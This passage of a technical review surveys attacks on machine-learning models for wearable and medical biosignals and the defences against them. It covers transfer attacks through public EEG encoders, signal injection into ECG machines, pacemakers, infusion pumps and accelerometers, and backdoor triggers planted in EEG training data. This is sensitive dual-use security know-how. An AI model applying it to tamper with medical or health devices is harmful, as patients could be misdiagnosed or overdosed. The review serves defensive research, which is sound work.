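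Sah and Ghasemzadeh favour shared features as the explanation for transfer. Across most of their experiments, targeted attacks transferred better when the target model was also good at classifying the source model's unaltered recordings, though transfer from wrist to chest did not fit this pattern. They advise manufacturers to train on private data and to consider decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which resisted targeted attacks better. But the untargeted attacks in the table fooled decision trees 80% to 86% of the time, so the advice about classifiers helps only if an arbitrary wrong answer does no harm.

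### One compromised sensor among several

An attacker may know the model but control only some of the devices that supply its data. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) studies this case with a model that combines data from all three MHEALTH devices. The attacker can read and change the data from the ankle device, but can neither read nor change the data from the chest and wrist devices.

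The attacker trains a network, called a generator, that takes the ankle readings and produces changes to them. Training it also requires estimates of the other two devices' readings, because the model's output depends on all three. A second network, trained on other people's data from all three devices, estimates the missing readings from the ankle data.

When the researchers trained the generator on true readings from every device, the attack produced the chosen activity more than half the time, even for the hardest pair of activities. The generator still saw only the ankle data during the attack. Success fell when the estimates came from a network trained on five people, and fell further with three. Some attacks worked even with poor estimates; for instance, the model still mistook arm raising for walking, but seldom for jogging or jumping. For walking, the altered ankle readings influenced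 the model's answer most, so errors in the other devices' estimated readings mattered less.

The ankle was a good choice for the attacker, since a model that used the ankle device alone could already identify most activities. In a follow-up, *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023), Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues attacked through each device in turn. Their success rates, averaged over all pairs of activities, were about 83% for the ankle, 53% for the wrist and 43% for the chest. A defender who can't secure every device would do well to start with the most influential one. In *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata likewise propose basing defences on how critical each sensor is.

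The 2023 paper also offers a defence. Training leaves out random inputs, so the model learns to classify activities with some sensors missing. In use, the system computes the probability of the detected activity from all devices, then again without each device in turn. If the probability of "running" drops sharply without the ankle device, that device is suspect. The attacker can't influence the result computed without that device, so this check is harder to evade than one that looks for odd patterns in the signal.

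In tests on Kurniawan and colleagues' own attacks, the check missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged no more than 6% of clean recordings. Each recording lasted ten seconds, so a system that checked continuously could raise about 22 false alarms an hour and would need to wait for several warnings in a row. The check identified 92% of the compromised sensors, and 72% of the sensors it flagged were compromised. The system can then carry on without the suspect device. Average precision and recall stayed at 97% or higher, though without the ankle device only 71% of the recordings labelled "climbing stairs" were correct.

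The check works only if data from the remaining sensors can distinguish the true activity from the false one. It did worse, for example, when an attacker used the wrist device to make standing look like sitting. An adaptive attacker would choose such pairs. There may also be a gap between the thresholds. The model accepted an activity at a probability above 0.6, but in one series of tests the check examined only activities above 0.7, so an attack that aimed for 0.65 would have gone unchecked. Using the same threshold for both would close that gap. The tested attacks were not designed to find such gaps.

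### A public encoder as the way in

Foundation encoders make transfer easier because they give the attacker part of the target system. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu consider a company that downloads a public EEG encoder, adapts it with its own data and keeps the result private. Their attacker has the public encoder and a few labelled recordings for the same task, but never queries the private model.

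The encoder turns a recording into a list of features but does not classify it, so the attacker has no classification loss to increase. To create one, the attacker runs the labelled recordings through the encoder and averages the features for each class to get a prototype. For an emotion detector, the prototypes are typical feature lists for "negative", "neutral" and "positive" recordings. The similarity of a new recording to each prototype then serves as a makeshift classifier. A single FGSM step changes the recording so that its features look less like the correct prototype and more like the others. If the private model still uses roughly the same features, it will probably make the same mistake.

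Recordings of the same class vary between people and sessions, and large variation along a few directions in the features can hide the differences between classes. Cong, Liu and Wu correct the prototypes for this by rescaling the features to reduce the influence of those directions. Estimates of the variation are unreliable with only 20 recordings per class, so the researchers move each estimated variance 40% of the way towards the average. For example, variances of 9 and 1, with an average of 5, become 7.4 and 2.6. When the task was recognising imagined movements in new people, this adjustment increased the average accuracy lost to the attack from 13.6 points with plain rescaling to 20.1.

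The experiments covered three general encoders, LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod, on three tasks: identifying which of four movements a person was imagining, recognising three emotions in people watching films, and detecting seizures. A fourth encoder, MIRepNet, specialises in imagined movement. The private models used the encoders through either linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on the unchanged encoder's features, or full fine-tuning, which also continues training the encoder.

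Each channel was rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the budget was 0.1, so the attack could change each sample by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, before and after the attack, for people whose recordings were not used to train the private model. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading for seizures because 91% of the recordings contained none, so a model that classified every recording as seizure-free would have 91% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

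| Task (chance level) | Encoder | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement (25%) | LaBraM | 48.0% → 23.6% | 52.3% → 37.0% |
| | Neuro-GPT | 41.2% → 15.6% | 54.9% → 38.6% |
| | CBraMod | 45.4% → 13.5% | 53.7% → 46.8% |
| | MIRepNet | 49.7% → 5.6% | 58.3% → 9.7% |
| Emotion (33%) | LaBraM | 53.9% → 33.4% | 55.4% → 47.7% |
| | Neuro-GPT | 46.0% → 23.8% | 53.4% → 48.3% |
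| | CBraMod | 51.7% → 36.0% | 52.7% → 45.0% |
| Seizure (50%) | LaBraM | 55.6% → 31.2% | 59.0% → 48.7% |
| | Neuro-GPT | 65.4% → 7.2% | 68.5% → 62.9% |
| | CBraMod | 54.0% → 33.8% | 58.8% → 53.2% |

Several results fall well below chance. A seizure detector with a balanced accuracy of 7.2% is wrong far more often than random guessing would be, so the attack is pushing it toward wrong answers rather than just hiding the signal. With only two classes, any wrong answer is also the one a targeted attack would aim for.

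The attack on the three general encoders cut balanced accuracy by 22.9 points on average, including tests on people whose data the private models were trained on. An existing attack that pushes the features away from their original values, without regard to the task, cut it by 5.9 points. Models trained by linear probing lost 31.8 points and fully fine-tuned models lost 14.0, presumably because fine-tuning moves the private model away from the public encoder. Halving the attack's budget to 0.05 reduced the average loss to 15.6 points, and doubling it to 0.2 raised the loss to 28.3.

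Many of these models were poor to begin with. A seizure detector at 54% is barely better than guessing and too inaccurate to deploy. The results for people already represented in the training data are more informative. The attack cut a fine-tuned LaBraM model's balanced accuracy at recognising emotions from 86.0% to 44.9%, but random noise alone cut it to 71.2%. Noise barely affected the corresponding CBraMod model, while the attack reduced its accuracy from 87.0% to 72.5%. That drop of nearly 15 points, in a reasonably good model that the attacker has never seen or queried, seems a fairer indication of the danger than the near-total failures in the table.

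The attacker needs few labelled recordings. In the tests on imagined movement, even one recording per class reduced accuracy by 2 to 19 points. The labelled recordings in the main experiments came from the same dataset as the private model's training data, which helps the attacker. Cong, Liu and Wu therefore repeated the imagined-movement test with recordings of one person from a different dataset, made with different equipment. With 74 recordings per class, accuracy still fell by 16.7 points on average.

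Access is a much bigger assumption. As in most laboratory attacks, the researchers edited the digital recording, in this case after it had been filtered and rescaled. The attacker also has to know which public encoder the company used, and the method as tested uses the correct label of each recording it alters. To supply that label, someone tampering with a live headset would have to guess what the wearer was feeling or imagining. *SW-ProxyCE* therefore demonstrates a weakness in the models but does not show how an attacker would exploit it in a headset.

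### Open encoders for pulse signals

Developers of wearables can now choose among similar public encoders for PPG. *WavesFM* (2026) uses three open-source ones, PaPaGei, Pulse-PPG and AnyPPG, for comparison. *Pulse-PPG* (2025) compared its encoder with PaPaGei using linear probing on 512 features per recording, so that one encoder could serve many tasks without retraining. This setup is convenient for developers, but it was also the more vulnerable one in the EEG tests.

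An encoder's weakness might even pass to models that don't contain the encoder. *PPG-DISTILL* (Ni, Kataria and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to imitate the outputs and internal features of PaPaGei or of a larger version of GPT-PPG, another PPG encoder. The small model has about one-nineteenth as many parameters as the larger GPT-PPG and is meant to run on the wearable. Imitating GPT-PPG raised its F1 score for detecting atrial fibrillation from 0.64 to 0.77. A model that learns to reproduce an encoder's features could also reproduce its sensitivity to small changes in the input, although the two may differ enough to weaken a transfer attack.

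Nobody seems to have published an attack on any of these PPG encoders. The nearest work is *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021), which altered face videos of 11 people to change the pulse frequency that a detector reported. It did not involve a foundation encoder or a watch. The EEG results are a good reason to suspect the same weakness in PPG encoders, but PPG could be more robust. A pulse wave is much more regular than EEG, and a heart-rate estimate based on many beats may be harder to shift than a classification of an imagined movement. Testing this would be easy, since the encoders are public and the EEG attack takes one gradient calculation per recording.

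### Defences against transfer

One defence is to repair the signal before it reaches the model. *WearGuard* (2025) does this for motion sensors with a small autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording into a few numbers and rebuilds it. It learns to turn altered recordings back into clean ones, and several other networks guide its training. A second part of the defence trains the activity-recognition model to give consistent results over time and to preserve the relationships between activities in its features. Against four well-known attacks, the two parts together recovered more than 85% of the model's accuracy on clean data. A model that is normally right 90% of the time would therefore be right more than 76.5% of the time under attack.

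The autoencoder may work well against transferred attacks because an attacker who computes changes on an unprotected model doesn't account for the repair step. An attacker who knows about that step can include it in the gradient calculation and search for changes that still work after the repair. Without a test against this kind of adaptive attack, the 85% figure shouldn't be read as a worst case. The poor results of CardioDefense, which cleaned ECGs in a similar way, are another reason for caution.

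Pre-training the encoder to resist attacks would deal with the shared weakness at its source. Some PPG encoders already learn to tolerate poor signals. SiamQuality, for example, learns to produce similar features for high-quality and low-quality recordings, according to *AnyPPG* (2025). That should help with a loose strap, but not necessarily against an attacker. Robust pre-training would instead use adversarial training to teach the encoder to produce nearly the same features for a recording and for the most damaging alteration of it within the attacker's budget.

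The benefit for a model built by linear probing is easy to calculate. Its score is a weighted sum of the features, so

change in score ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖Δh‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector, and ‖Δh‖ is the distance the features move. If the weights have length 2 and no permitted change to the recording can move the features by more than 0.1, the score can't move by more than 0.2. Any decision with a larger margin is safe, whatever task the developer has chosen. The difficulty is to establish the 0.1, because adversarial training doesn't prove any such limit. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so a developer who fine-tunes it would have to test it again. This creates an awkward choice, since fine-tuning gave the EEG models some protection against transfer but could undo the protection from robust pre-training.

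Keeping the finished model secret makes an attack harder, but it is the weakest of these defences. Query limits and alarms for suspicious queries can't stop an attack that makes no queries. Kurniawan and colleagues note that an attacker who can use the model may be able to reconstruct it from its outputs. The transfer tests between motion datasets suggest that private training data helps most when it differs greatly from public data. But a manufacturer wants a model that works for new people in ordinary conditions, and such a model has to learn many of the features that public models learn. A company that builds on a public encoder should therefore assume that attackers have it too, and test its product before release with attacks built on that encoder.

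## False signals injected into the sensor itself

Signal injection makes the sensor itself produce a false recording, whereas most of the attacks so far altered a recording after a device had made it. The attacker therefore needs no access to the file or the model. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) surveyed attacks that create a mismatch between a physical quantity and its digital value. Holding a flame to a thermometer doesn't count, because the thermometer then reports the heat correctly. At the time, researchers had publicly demonstrated such attacks only in laboratories.

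### Wires that pick up radio waves

*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (Yu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts that most sensors share. A sensing element turns a physical quantity into a voltage, an amplifier enlarges it, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and a converter samples the result and turns it into numbers. The wires between these parts act as weak antennas and can pick up a few stray thousandths of a volt. This hardly affects a digital chip that runs on 2 volts and treats anything above 1 volt as a 1. But the heart's signal at the skin is only about a thousandth of a volt, so the same interference can obscure it.

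Much of this interference oscillates far too fast to pass for a heartbeat or a voice. A perfect amplifier would enlarge it and leave the filter to remove it. Real amplifiers also distort their input slightly, and the simplest form of distortion adds a squared term:

output = A·v + B·v²

Here v is the incoming voltage, A is the intended amplification and B is a small constant. A fast wave swings equally above and below zero, so its average is zero. Its square is never negative and averages h²/2 for a wave of height h. If the height rises from 2 to 4 units, that average rises from 2 to 8. An attacker who slowly varies the strength of a fast wave therefore creates a slow voltage inside the amplifier that rises and falls with the wave's strength. The filter removes the fast wave and lets the slow voltage through as if it were a real measurement.

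Attackers don't always gain this much control. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) distinguishes attackers who can only disturb the readings from those who can produce a particular false waveform and those who can produce any waveform. In this framework, a reading counts as disturbed only if its error is larger than noise and rounding would normally cause.

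In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) tested cardiac devices. These devices already filter out fast interference, so an attacker has to send slow signals in the heart's frequency range, which wires pick up poorly. In one test, the researchers connected an ECG machine to a device simulating ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. Under attack, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. The attack was easier than it would be in a hospital because two of the machine's leads were disconnected and lay within 5 cm of the transmitter.

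The team also attacked three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. These devices pace the heart, meaning they stimulate it, when they detect no natural beat, so false beats can stop the pacing. In open air, the attack stopped all four devices from pacing, at typical maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. It also made one defibrillator deliver a shock from 1.67 metres away.

Implants operate inside the body, however, not in open air. When the researchers submerged the devices and their leads in salt water, which conducts electricity much as the body does, they couldn't stop any device from pacing. With only the tips of the leads in the water, the attack worked on both devices they tested, but only from 3 to 5 cm away. In an artificial human body, it worked on one device from up to 8 cm away, in two trials. Foo Kune and colleagues concluded that their results did not reveal an urgent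 risk to public health. That conclusion applies less well to wearables, whose electrodes and wires are outside the body.

The consumer microphones in the same study lacked the filters of the cardiac devices. The researchers injected speech and music into them from one to two metres away without making any sound in the room. During a phone call, the injected speech came through clearly, with the caller's real voice still audible behind it. An emotion-recognition model that used such a microphone would have analysed the injected speech.

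EEG signals are weaker still, typically tens of millionths of a volt at the scalp. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used radio to inject false brain waves, in what they believe was the first remote attack on the hardware of an EEG device. Xu, writing on a Harvard science site, reports that the attack worked on a research device, an open-source device and a consumer headset. The researchers could type any phrase on a brain-controlled keyboard, crash a drone and make a meditation tool report a false meditative state. Distance and obstacles weakened the effect.

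The meditation result is the most relevant to emotion recognition because the false output was a judgement about the user's state of mind. *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms* (Hossen, Tu and Hei, 2023), which also covers physical signal injection, lists emotion recognition and estimates of mental workload among the uses of EEG. The meditation flaw has a severity rating of 6.5 out of 10 in a public record on Vulners, a database of security weaknesses. According to the record, the app does not indicate strong radio interference or warn that its report may be misleading. A false report of calm does little harm to someone meditating at home, but Armengol-Urpi and colleagues warn that the same kind of attack could cause serious misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests.

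### Sensors blinded by light or shaken by sound

Above a certain brightness, a light detector saturates, meaning its output barely changes as the light varies. Park, Son and colleagues (2016), in *This ain't your dose*, used this to mislead two hospital infusion pumps, which deliver medicine into a vein at a set rate. Each pump's sensor shone infrared light across a small chamber and counted drops as they briefly dimmed the light.

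Extra infrared light saturated the detector and hid the real drops. One pump responded to the apparent shortage by pumping faster, delivering about 18 mL in ten minutes when set to deliver 5 mL. It sped up only at settings below 76.5 mL an hour. The other pump's sensor was blinded too, but its pumping rate didn't change. Varying the brightness of the extra light created false drops, which made both pumps slow down. The first pump delivered about 6 mL in ten minutes when set to deliver 10 mL.

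The first pump had an alarm for abnormal drop counts, but the alarm relied on the same sensor the researchers were deceiving, and they found patterns of light that avoided triggering it. A pump can also calculate its delivery rate from its motor speed, and the drop sensor is meant to make that rate more accurate. On the first pump, this safeguard gave the attacker a way to cause an overdose. The researchers took their measurements with a light source about 10 cm from the sensor. They also deceived a sensor from 12 metres, although aiming a narrow beam at a small detector is hard at that distance.

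Accelerometers have a mechanical weakness. Inside the common kind is a tiny mass on springs, and the sensor calculates acceleration from how far the mass has moved:

a = −k·d / m

An accelerometer works out acceleration from how far a mass on springs is displaced, so anything that moves the mass, including sound, registers as acceleration. At most pitches the effect is tiny, but at the mass's natural frequency each push from the sound arrives in time with the mass's own movement, and the movement builds up, as when someone pushes a child on a swing.

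*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) identified two ways this vibration becomes a believable reading. First, if the filter lets the vibration through, the converter may sample it too slowly. For example, when the mass completes exactly one cycle between samples, every sample measures it in the same position and the software records a steady acceleration. Second, the amplifier cuts off the peaks of a vibration that exceeds its limits, and if it cuts one side more than the other, the average is no longer zero. Of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, 15 were vulnerable through the filter and 13 through the amplifier.

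The researchers also made a fitness tracker count 3,000 false steps an hour. Someone who wanted to deceive an insurer could just shake the tracker, so the attack matters more when the attacker can't touch the device. For example, false movement might make a watch discard good pulse recordings if, like Apple's, it keeps only those made while the wearer is still. Trippel and colleagues didn't test this. The attacker also had to study an identical device beforehand, and in the tests on individual accelerometers the sound came from only 10 cm away.

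### Authentic data, false reading

Encryption and digital signatures don't stop signal injection. A valid signature proves that a particular device produced a recording and that nobody has changed it since. Both remain true even when interference has entered through the wires. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen say that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself.

A robust model doesn't solve the problem either, because a false heartbeat of normal height is about 100 times the usual perturbation budget for an ECG. A model trained to ignore changes of this size would also have to ignore real heartbeats. In the *Ghost Talk* test, the simulated patient had a fatal rhythm while the machine displayed a pulse of 66. A classifier that correctly labelled the false beats a regular rhythm would still have missed the patient's fatal one.

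Ono and colleagues seldom succeeded in feeding subtly altered beats into a physical sensor. Replacing the whole rhythm may be easier because it requires less precision. Defences therefore have to establish whether the signal came from the body, which is hard for a model to do from the finished recording alone.

### Keeping false signals out

The most direct defence is a conductive shield. Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam with conductive material, leaving large holes for the lens, buttons and microphone, and an attacker then needed about 10,000 times as much power for the same effect. Because the power needed in open space grows with the square of the distance, the shield would cut the range of an attack at the same power roughly a hundredfold, from a metre to about a centimetre. No sensor can be completely enclosed, though, because an electrode has to touch the skin and a pulse sensor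 has to let in light.

Measuring the voltage difference between two nearby wires removes interference that reaches both equally. Suppose a heartbeat adds 1 millivolt to one wire and interference adds 20 to each. Subtracting 20 from 21 leaves the heartbeat. If the second wire picks up only 19, the result is 2 millivolts, so the error is as large as the heartbeat. In tests on a two-wire pacemaker lead, this technique cut the power of the interference about a thousandfold.

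Filters work well against interference outside the frequency range of the real signal. Barua and Al Faruque (2022) point out in *Sensor Security* that filters can't remove a false signal inside that range without removing the real one too. This is why the heart devices in *Ghost Talk* resisted fast interference but not slow false beats.

Foo Kune and colleagues also proposed measuring the interference with a separate conductor. The device divides the interference level it measures now by the level it recorded in a quiet place. In their open-air tests, pacing stopped only when this ratio was 2.1 or higher. A similar measurement could have supplied the warning missing from the meditation app. The device can also use the second conductor to estimate the false signal and subtract it. In a trial on one attack waveform, this left large errors at first but soon recovered a fairly clean heartbeat.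 Barua and Al Faruque object that the two conductors pick up slightly different interference because they are in different places. Subtraction also fails once a sensor has saturated, because its output no longer contains the real signal. It seems safer to use the second conductor mainly as an alarm.

### Checks that an attacker can't predict

A sensor that sends out its own light can test whether the light it receives is its own. PyCRA, a method from 2015, switches the emitter off at random moments. The detector should then receive nothing, so any signal must come from somewhere else. An attacker who shines a steady light fails the first check. An attacker who guesses whether the emitter is off, and is right half the time, would pass ten independent checks on average once in 1,024 attempts.

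Park and colleagues suggested switching the infusion pump's emitter off at random. They also suggested a simpler check that treats anything brighter than the emitter's normal maximum as false, since drops can only dim the light. But *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016), which shares four of the pump study's five researchers, defeated defences that rely on the timing of such switching. Its attackers didn't have to guess when the emitter would switch off. Barua and Al Faruque concluded that no effective general defence existed for sensors that emit their own signal. Random switching still makes an attack harder, but the estimate of one in 1,024 assumes that the attacker can't react in time.

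Most ECG and EEG devices only receive signals, so they have no emitter to switch off. A pacemaker is an exception because it can stimulate the heart. For a brief period after each beat, heart tissue can't respond to a small pulse. *Ghost Talk* proposes sending such a pulse immediately after the device detects a beat. If another beat appears right away, either the first was false or interference created the second, and the device should stop relying on the signal.

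An attacker who can't see the real heartbeat might still pass the check by chance. If the tissue is unresponsive for 200 milliseconds of a one-second heartbeat, a randomly timed false beat falls in that period one time in five. Three false beats would all do so 0.8% of the time if their timings were independent. The true figure would be higher, because false beats usually come at regular intervals, so one lucky guess makes the next more likely. The researchers tested the tissue's response only in a computer model of the heart and said that the method needed medical study. If the check fails, the pacemaker could pace at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the sensor.

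To defend accelerometers, Trippel and colleagues varied the timing of the measurements. In one method, the device samples at random moments, so it measures a sound-driven vibration at different points in its cycle, and the positive and negative values tend to cancel. Averaging 100 such samples typically reduces the vibration to about 7% of its height. In the other method, the device averages two samples taken half a cycle apart. If the vibration adds 0.8 to the first, it subtracts 0.8 from the second, so the average is correct as long as the wearer's own movement has barely changed in between.

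Both methods reduce the false readings that come from a weak filter. They don't help when the amplifier has clipped the signal unevenly, because this shifts the average voltage before sampling, and every sample then includes the shift. The 13 accelerometers with that weakness need better hardware, such as an amplifier with a wider range.

### Comparing signals that the body links

A heartbeat produces an electrical spike in the chest and, a fraction of a second later, a pulse at the wrist. An attacker who forges only one of these signals must match its timing to the other. The previous section's check for a compromised motion sensor used the same kind of redundancy, with several devices recording one activity.

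*Know Me by My Pulse* (Shao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) suggests checks of this kind for a smartwatch that recognises its owner from the pulse signal. The watch uses four channels of light, two green, one red and one infrared. In tests with 26 people, it wrongly accepted a different person 0.48% of the time. In live trials with 20 users, it rejected every impostor once its sensors had warmed up. But the impostors were other people wearing the watch, and nobody tried to inject a forged pulse. Shao and colleagues argue that a convincing forgery would need something like an artificial arm with realistic blood flow. They propose three further defences but didn't test them.

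The first is a random sequence of light colours or intensities in each four-second window. The watch keeps the sequence secret until the window closes, and a forged signal on the wrong channel lowers the match with the owner's pulse. If the watch chose among three colours in each of eight time slots, someone guessing blindly would get the whole sequence right once in 6,561 attempts. However, the lights reveal the sequence as they shine, so a device under the strap might detect each colour and respond. *Sampling Race* is a good reason to test this. A sequence that leaves gaps in the channels might also lock out genuine owners, because the model identified the wearer about 44% of the time with only one green channel, compared with 88% with all four.

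The second proposal compares the pulse signal with the accelerometer, which can detect the tiny movement of the wrist at each heartbeat. The measure is called magnitude-squared coherence:

C = |S_xy|² / (S_xx · S_yy)

At a given frequency, S_xx and S_yy are the strengths of the two signals and S_xy measures how consistently they move together, each averaged over several segments of the recording. C is close to 1 if one signal keeps a steady delay and proportion relative to the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Yesterday's recording of the owner's pulse would have the right shape but would drift out of step with today's wrist movements.

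The length of the recording matters because a real pulse of 60 beats a minute and a forged one of 61 drift apart by only a fifteenth of a beat in four seconds, but by a whole beat in a minute. C also equals 1 for any signals when there is only one segment, so a short window may not give a useful result. Walking is another difficulty, because arm movement can drown out the heartbeat in the accelerometer signal and also disturb the pulse signal. The two signals could then agree because of the movement rather than the heart. Shao and colleagues do not specify the frequency or the threshold, both of which would affect how often the check rejects genuine owners.

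An attacker could in principle also use sound to forge the accelerometer reading, but would have to keep the two false signals synchronised. This is much harder than the fitness-tracker attack, where any movement that resembled a step was enough.

The third proposal is an autoencoder trained only on the owner's clean pulses. A large error in rebuilding a new pulse suggests a forgery. A replayed recording of the owner would probably pass, so the other two checks would still be needed. Illness can also change the pulse, so a health monitor that rejected every unfamiliar pulse might discard the signs of illness it was meant to detect. A heart monitor also has no easy fallback like the password a watch can request after wrongly rejecting its owner.

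These comparisons can show that two signals disagree, but not which one is false. A monitor that responds by withholding its reading avoids reporting a false result, but it also lets an attacker stop its readings by causing a disagreement. If the reading matters to someone's safety, the monitor should raise an alarm about the lost signal and prompt a check with a separate device.

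## A hidden trigger in brain-signal training data

An attacker can poison the training data to give the model a backdoor triggered by a crude pulse. Injecting that pulse later can make the model produce whatever answer the attacker wants, whereas an ordinary model would ignore it.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, were the first to hide such a trigger in EEG training data. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) published a revised version in a journal under the same title. Their trigger is a small voltage pulse that repeats at regular intervals. The attacker adds it to a few recordings, gives them all the same chosen label and puts them in the training set. The pulse predicts that label better than anything else in the recordings, so the model learns to associate the two, alongside the genuine patterns.

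### The poisoned training set

In symbols, the developer trains on

D′ = D ∪ {(aⱼ + k, c), for j = 1 to M}

D is the clean training set of N labelled recordings. The attacker supplies M further recordings aⱼ, adds the trigger k to each and labels them all with the target class c. M is much smaller than N. The attacker needs to know the format of D, such as the number of electrodes, the sampling rate and the typical signal strength, but doesn't need to see D itself. In the main experiments, k was a 20-millisecond voltage pulse repeated five times a second.

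The attacker wants a model f that gives the correct label, f(x) = y, for an untouched recording x, but gives the attacker's chosen class, f(x + k) = c, when the trigger k is added. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test recordings that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of recordings from other classes that the model assigns to c once they contain the trigger. Both measures are needed because a model that always answered c would have a perfect attack success rate but poor clean accuracy, while a model with good clean accuracy may have no backdoor or a very reliable one. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2023) also exclude recordings that the model got wrong before the trigger was added, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

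### Three tasks

The 2020 preprint used three public datasets. In the first, 16 people used a brain-controlled speller, and the model had to judge from their brains' reactions whether the speller had picked the right item. In the second, 14 people imagined moving their right hand or both feet. In the third, eight people watched flashing images, and the model had to detect the brain's response to the one they were looking for. The attacker's target labels were, in order, "good feedback", "both feet" and "target".

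Meng and colleagues poisoned recordings from one person, using about 10% as many recordings as were in the clean training set. They tested the model on someone whose recordings were in neither set. The table shows their results, using the largest pulse, for EEGNet, a compact neural network designed for EEG, and for older methods that combine the electrodes' signals and feed them to a linear classifier. The arrows show the change from a model trained on clean data to one trained on poisoned data.

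| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speller feedback | EEGNet | 64.8% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 90.8% |
| | Older method | 65.1% → 66.3% | 7.5% → 96.2% |
| Imagined movement | EEGNet | 62.9% → 62.1% | 5.0% → 86.6% |
| | Older method | 54.4% → 50.1% | 0.7% → 37.5% |
| Flashing images | EEGNet | 66.8% → 66.5% | 0.7% → 98.4% |
| | Older method | 63.7% → 61.3% | 8.1% → 99.5% |

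Poisoning the training data changed EEGNet's accuracy on clean signals by less than a percentage point. The model classified only about two in three clean signals correctly, but when the pulse was present it gave the attacker's chosen label about nine times in ten. A regular pulse is much easier to learn than a brain response that differs from person to person.

The attack can also lower accuracy on clean recordings, which can expose it. With the faintest pulse in the flashing-image data, EEGNet's clean accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.3%, and the attack success rate was only 5.8%. The pulse was presumably too weak for the model to learn, so the poisoned recordings acted only as wrongly labelled ones.

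Some of these pulses are hard to call small. The largest was 150% of the EEG's standard deviation in the imagined-movement data, but only 1% in the flashing-image data. Raw EEG often contains slow drifts that filtering later removes, so the 1% may understate how prominent the pulse was when it reached the model.

The 2023 version used pulses of 30% to 50% for imagined movement, on a harder task with four movements, and halved the share of poisoned training recordings to 5%. Meng and colleagues found that poisoning 4% was enough for an average attack success rate of 60% on the speller and movement tasks. For the flashing images, poisoning 1%, or about 70 of roughly 7,250 one-second recordings, was enough for a success rate of 80%.

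### Why the timing doesn't matter

Earlier attacks on EEG models were hard to carry out on a working headset because the attacker had to compute a different change for each electrode and recording, and needed the whole recording and its exact starting time in advance. A repeating pulse avoids these problems, because a one-second recording contains about five pulses wherever it begins. Meng and colleagues also shifted the pulse by a random amount in each poisoned recording, so that the model would learn its rhythm rather than its position. The attack still succeeded far more often than it did on clean models. The pulse also didn't have to be exactly as strong as it was in training.

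Wu and colleagues called this the most practical attack on brain-computer interfaces to date, though Dongrui Wu is also an author of the attack paper. Meng and colleagues added their pulses to stored files and left the hardware to future work. They suggest creating the pulse with electromagnetic interference near the electrodes, much as mains wiring adds a hum at 50 or 60 cycles a second. The radio attacks on EEG headsets in the previous section make this plausible, but an attacker would still have to produce this particular pulse at a suitable strength.

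Routine processing does not reliably remove the trigger. Many EEG systems subtract the average of all electrodes from each one, which removes a pulse that is identical everywhere. But if a 10-microvolt pulse reaches only 3 of 30 electrodes, the average is 1 microvolt, so subtracting it leaves 9 microvolts on those three. In the preprint's tests, pulses on a tenth to a third of the electrodes, chosen at random, often worked as well as pulses on all of them.

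### Public data, pooled across people

EEG research is unusually exposed to data poisoning. Recording is slow, so datasets are small, often with fewer than 20 people. Brains differ, so a model for a new user normally needs a tedious calibration session. Developers shorten this session through transfer learning, in which they pool other people's recordings, often from public datasets, and adapt the result to the new user. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset for developers to use. People usually have to register before downloading a dataset, so the attacker would also learn who had taken it.

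Few people would notice poisoned EEG data by looking at it, and users seldom inspect the raw signals anyway. Anyone can see that a photograph labelled "cat" shows a dog, but a few seconds of EEG labelled "right hand" look much like any others. Specialists do recognise some patterns, such as the sharp waves of a seizure, and might query a seizure labelled as normal.

Jiang and colleagues tested this route on four public datasets. Before training, they multiplied each person's recordings by a matrix A, chosen to give everyone the same average relationship between electrodes. This alignment makes people's recordings more comparable, but it doesn't remove the trigger, because A(x + k) = Ax + Ak, where x is the original recording and k is the added pulse. It changes the pulse's height at each electrode but not its rhythm.

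One of the most effective strategies tested for choosing which recordings to poison is to pick ones that a model classifies with great confidence and that differ from one another. Confidence probably helps because the pulse is then the only plausible explanation for the false label. If a recording clearly shows a left-hand movement but is labelled "right hand", the model can't learn that label from the brain activity. Because the recordings vary, the model learns to respond to the pulse in many kinds of recording.

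The table gives averages over the four datasets with 5% of the training data poisoned. Accuracy means balanced accuracy. For the last column, Jiang and colleagues retrained the whole network on correctly labelled recordings making up 20% of the new user's data.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no poison → chosen recordings | Attack success, random recordings | Attack success, chosen recordings | Chosen recordings, after retraining |
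|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 66.7% → 67.6% | 82.8% | 92.6% | 68.2% |
| DeepCNN | 67.6% → 67.8% | 68.1% | 89.0% | 43.7% |
| ShallowCNN | 66.3% → 66.0% | 27.0% | 61.9% | 37.6% |

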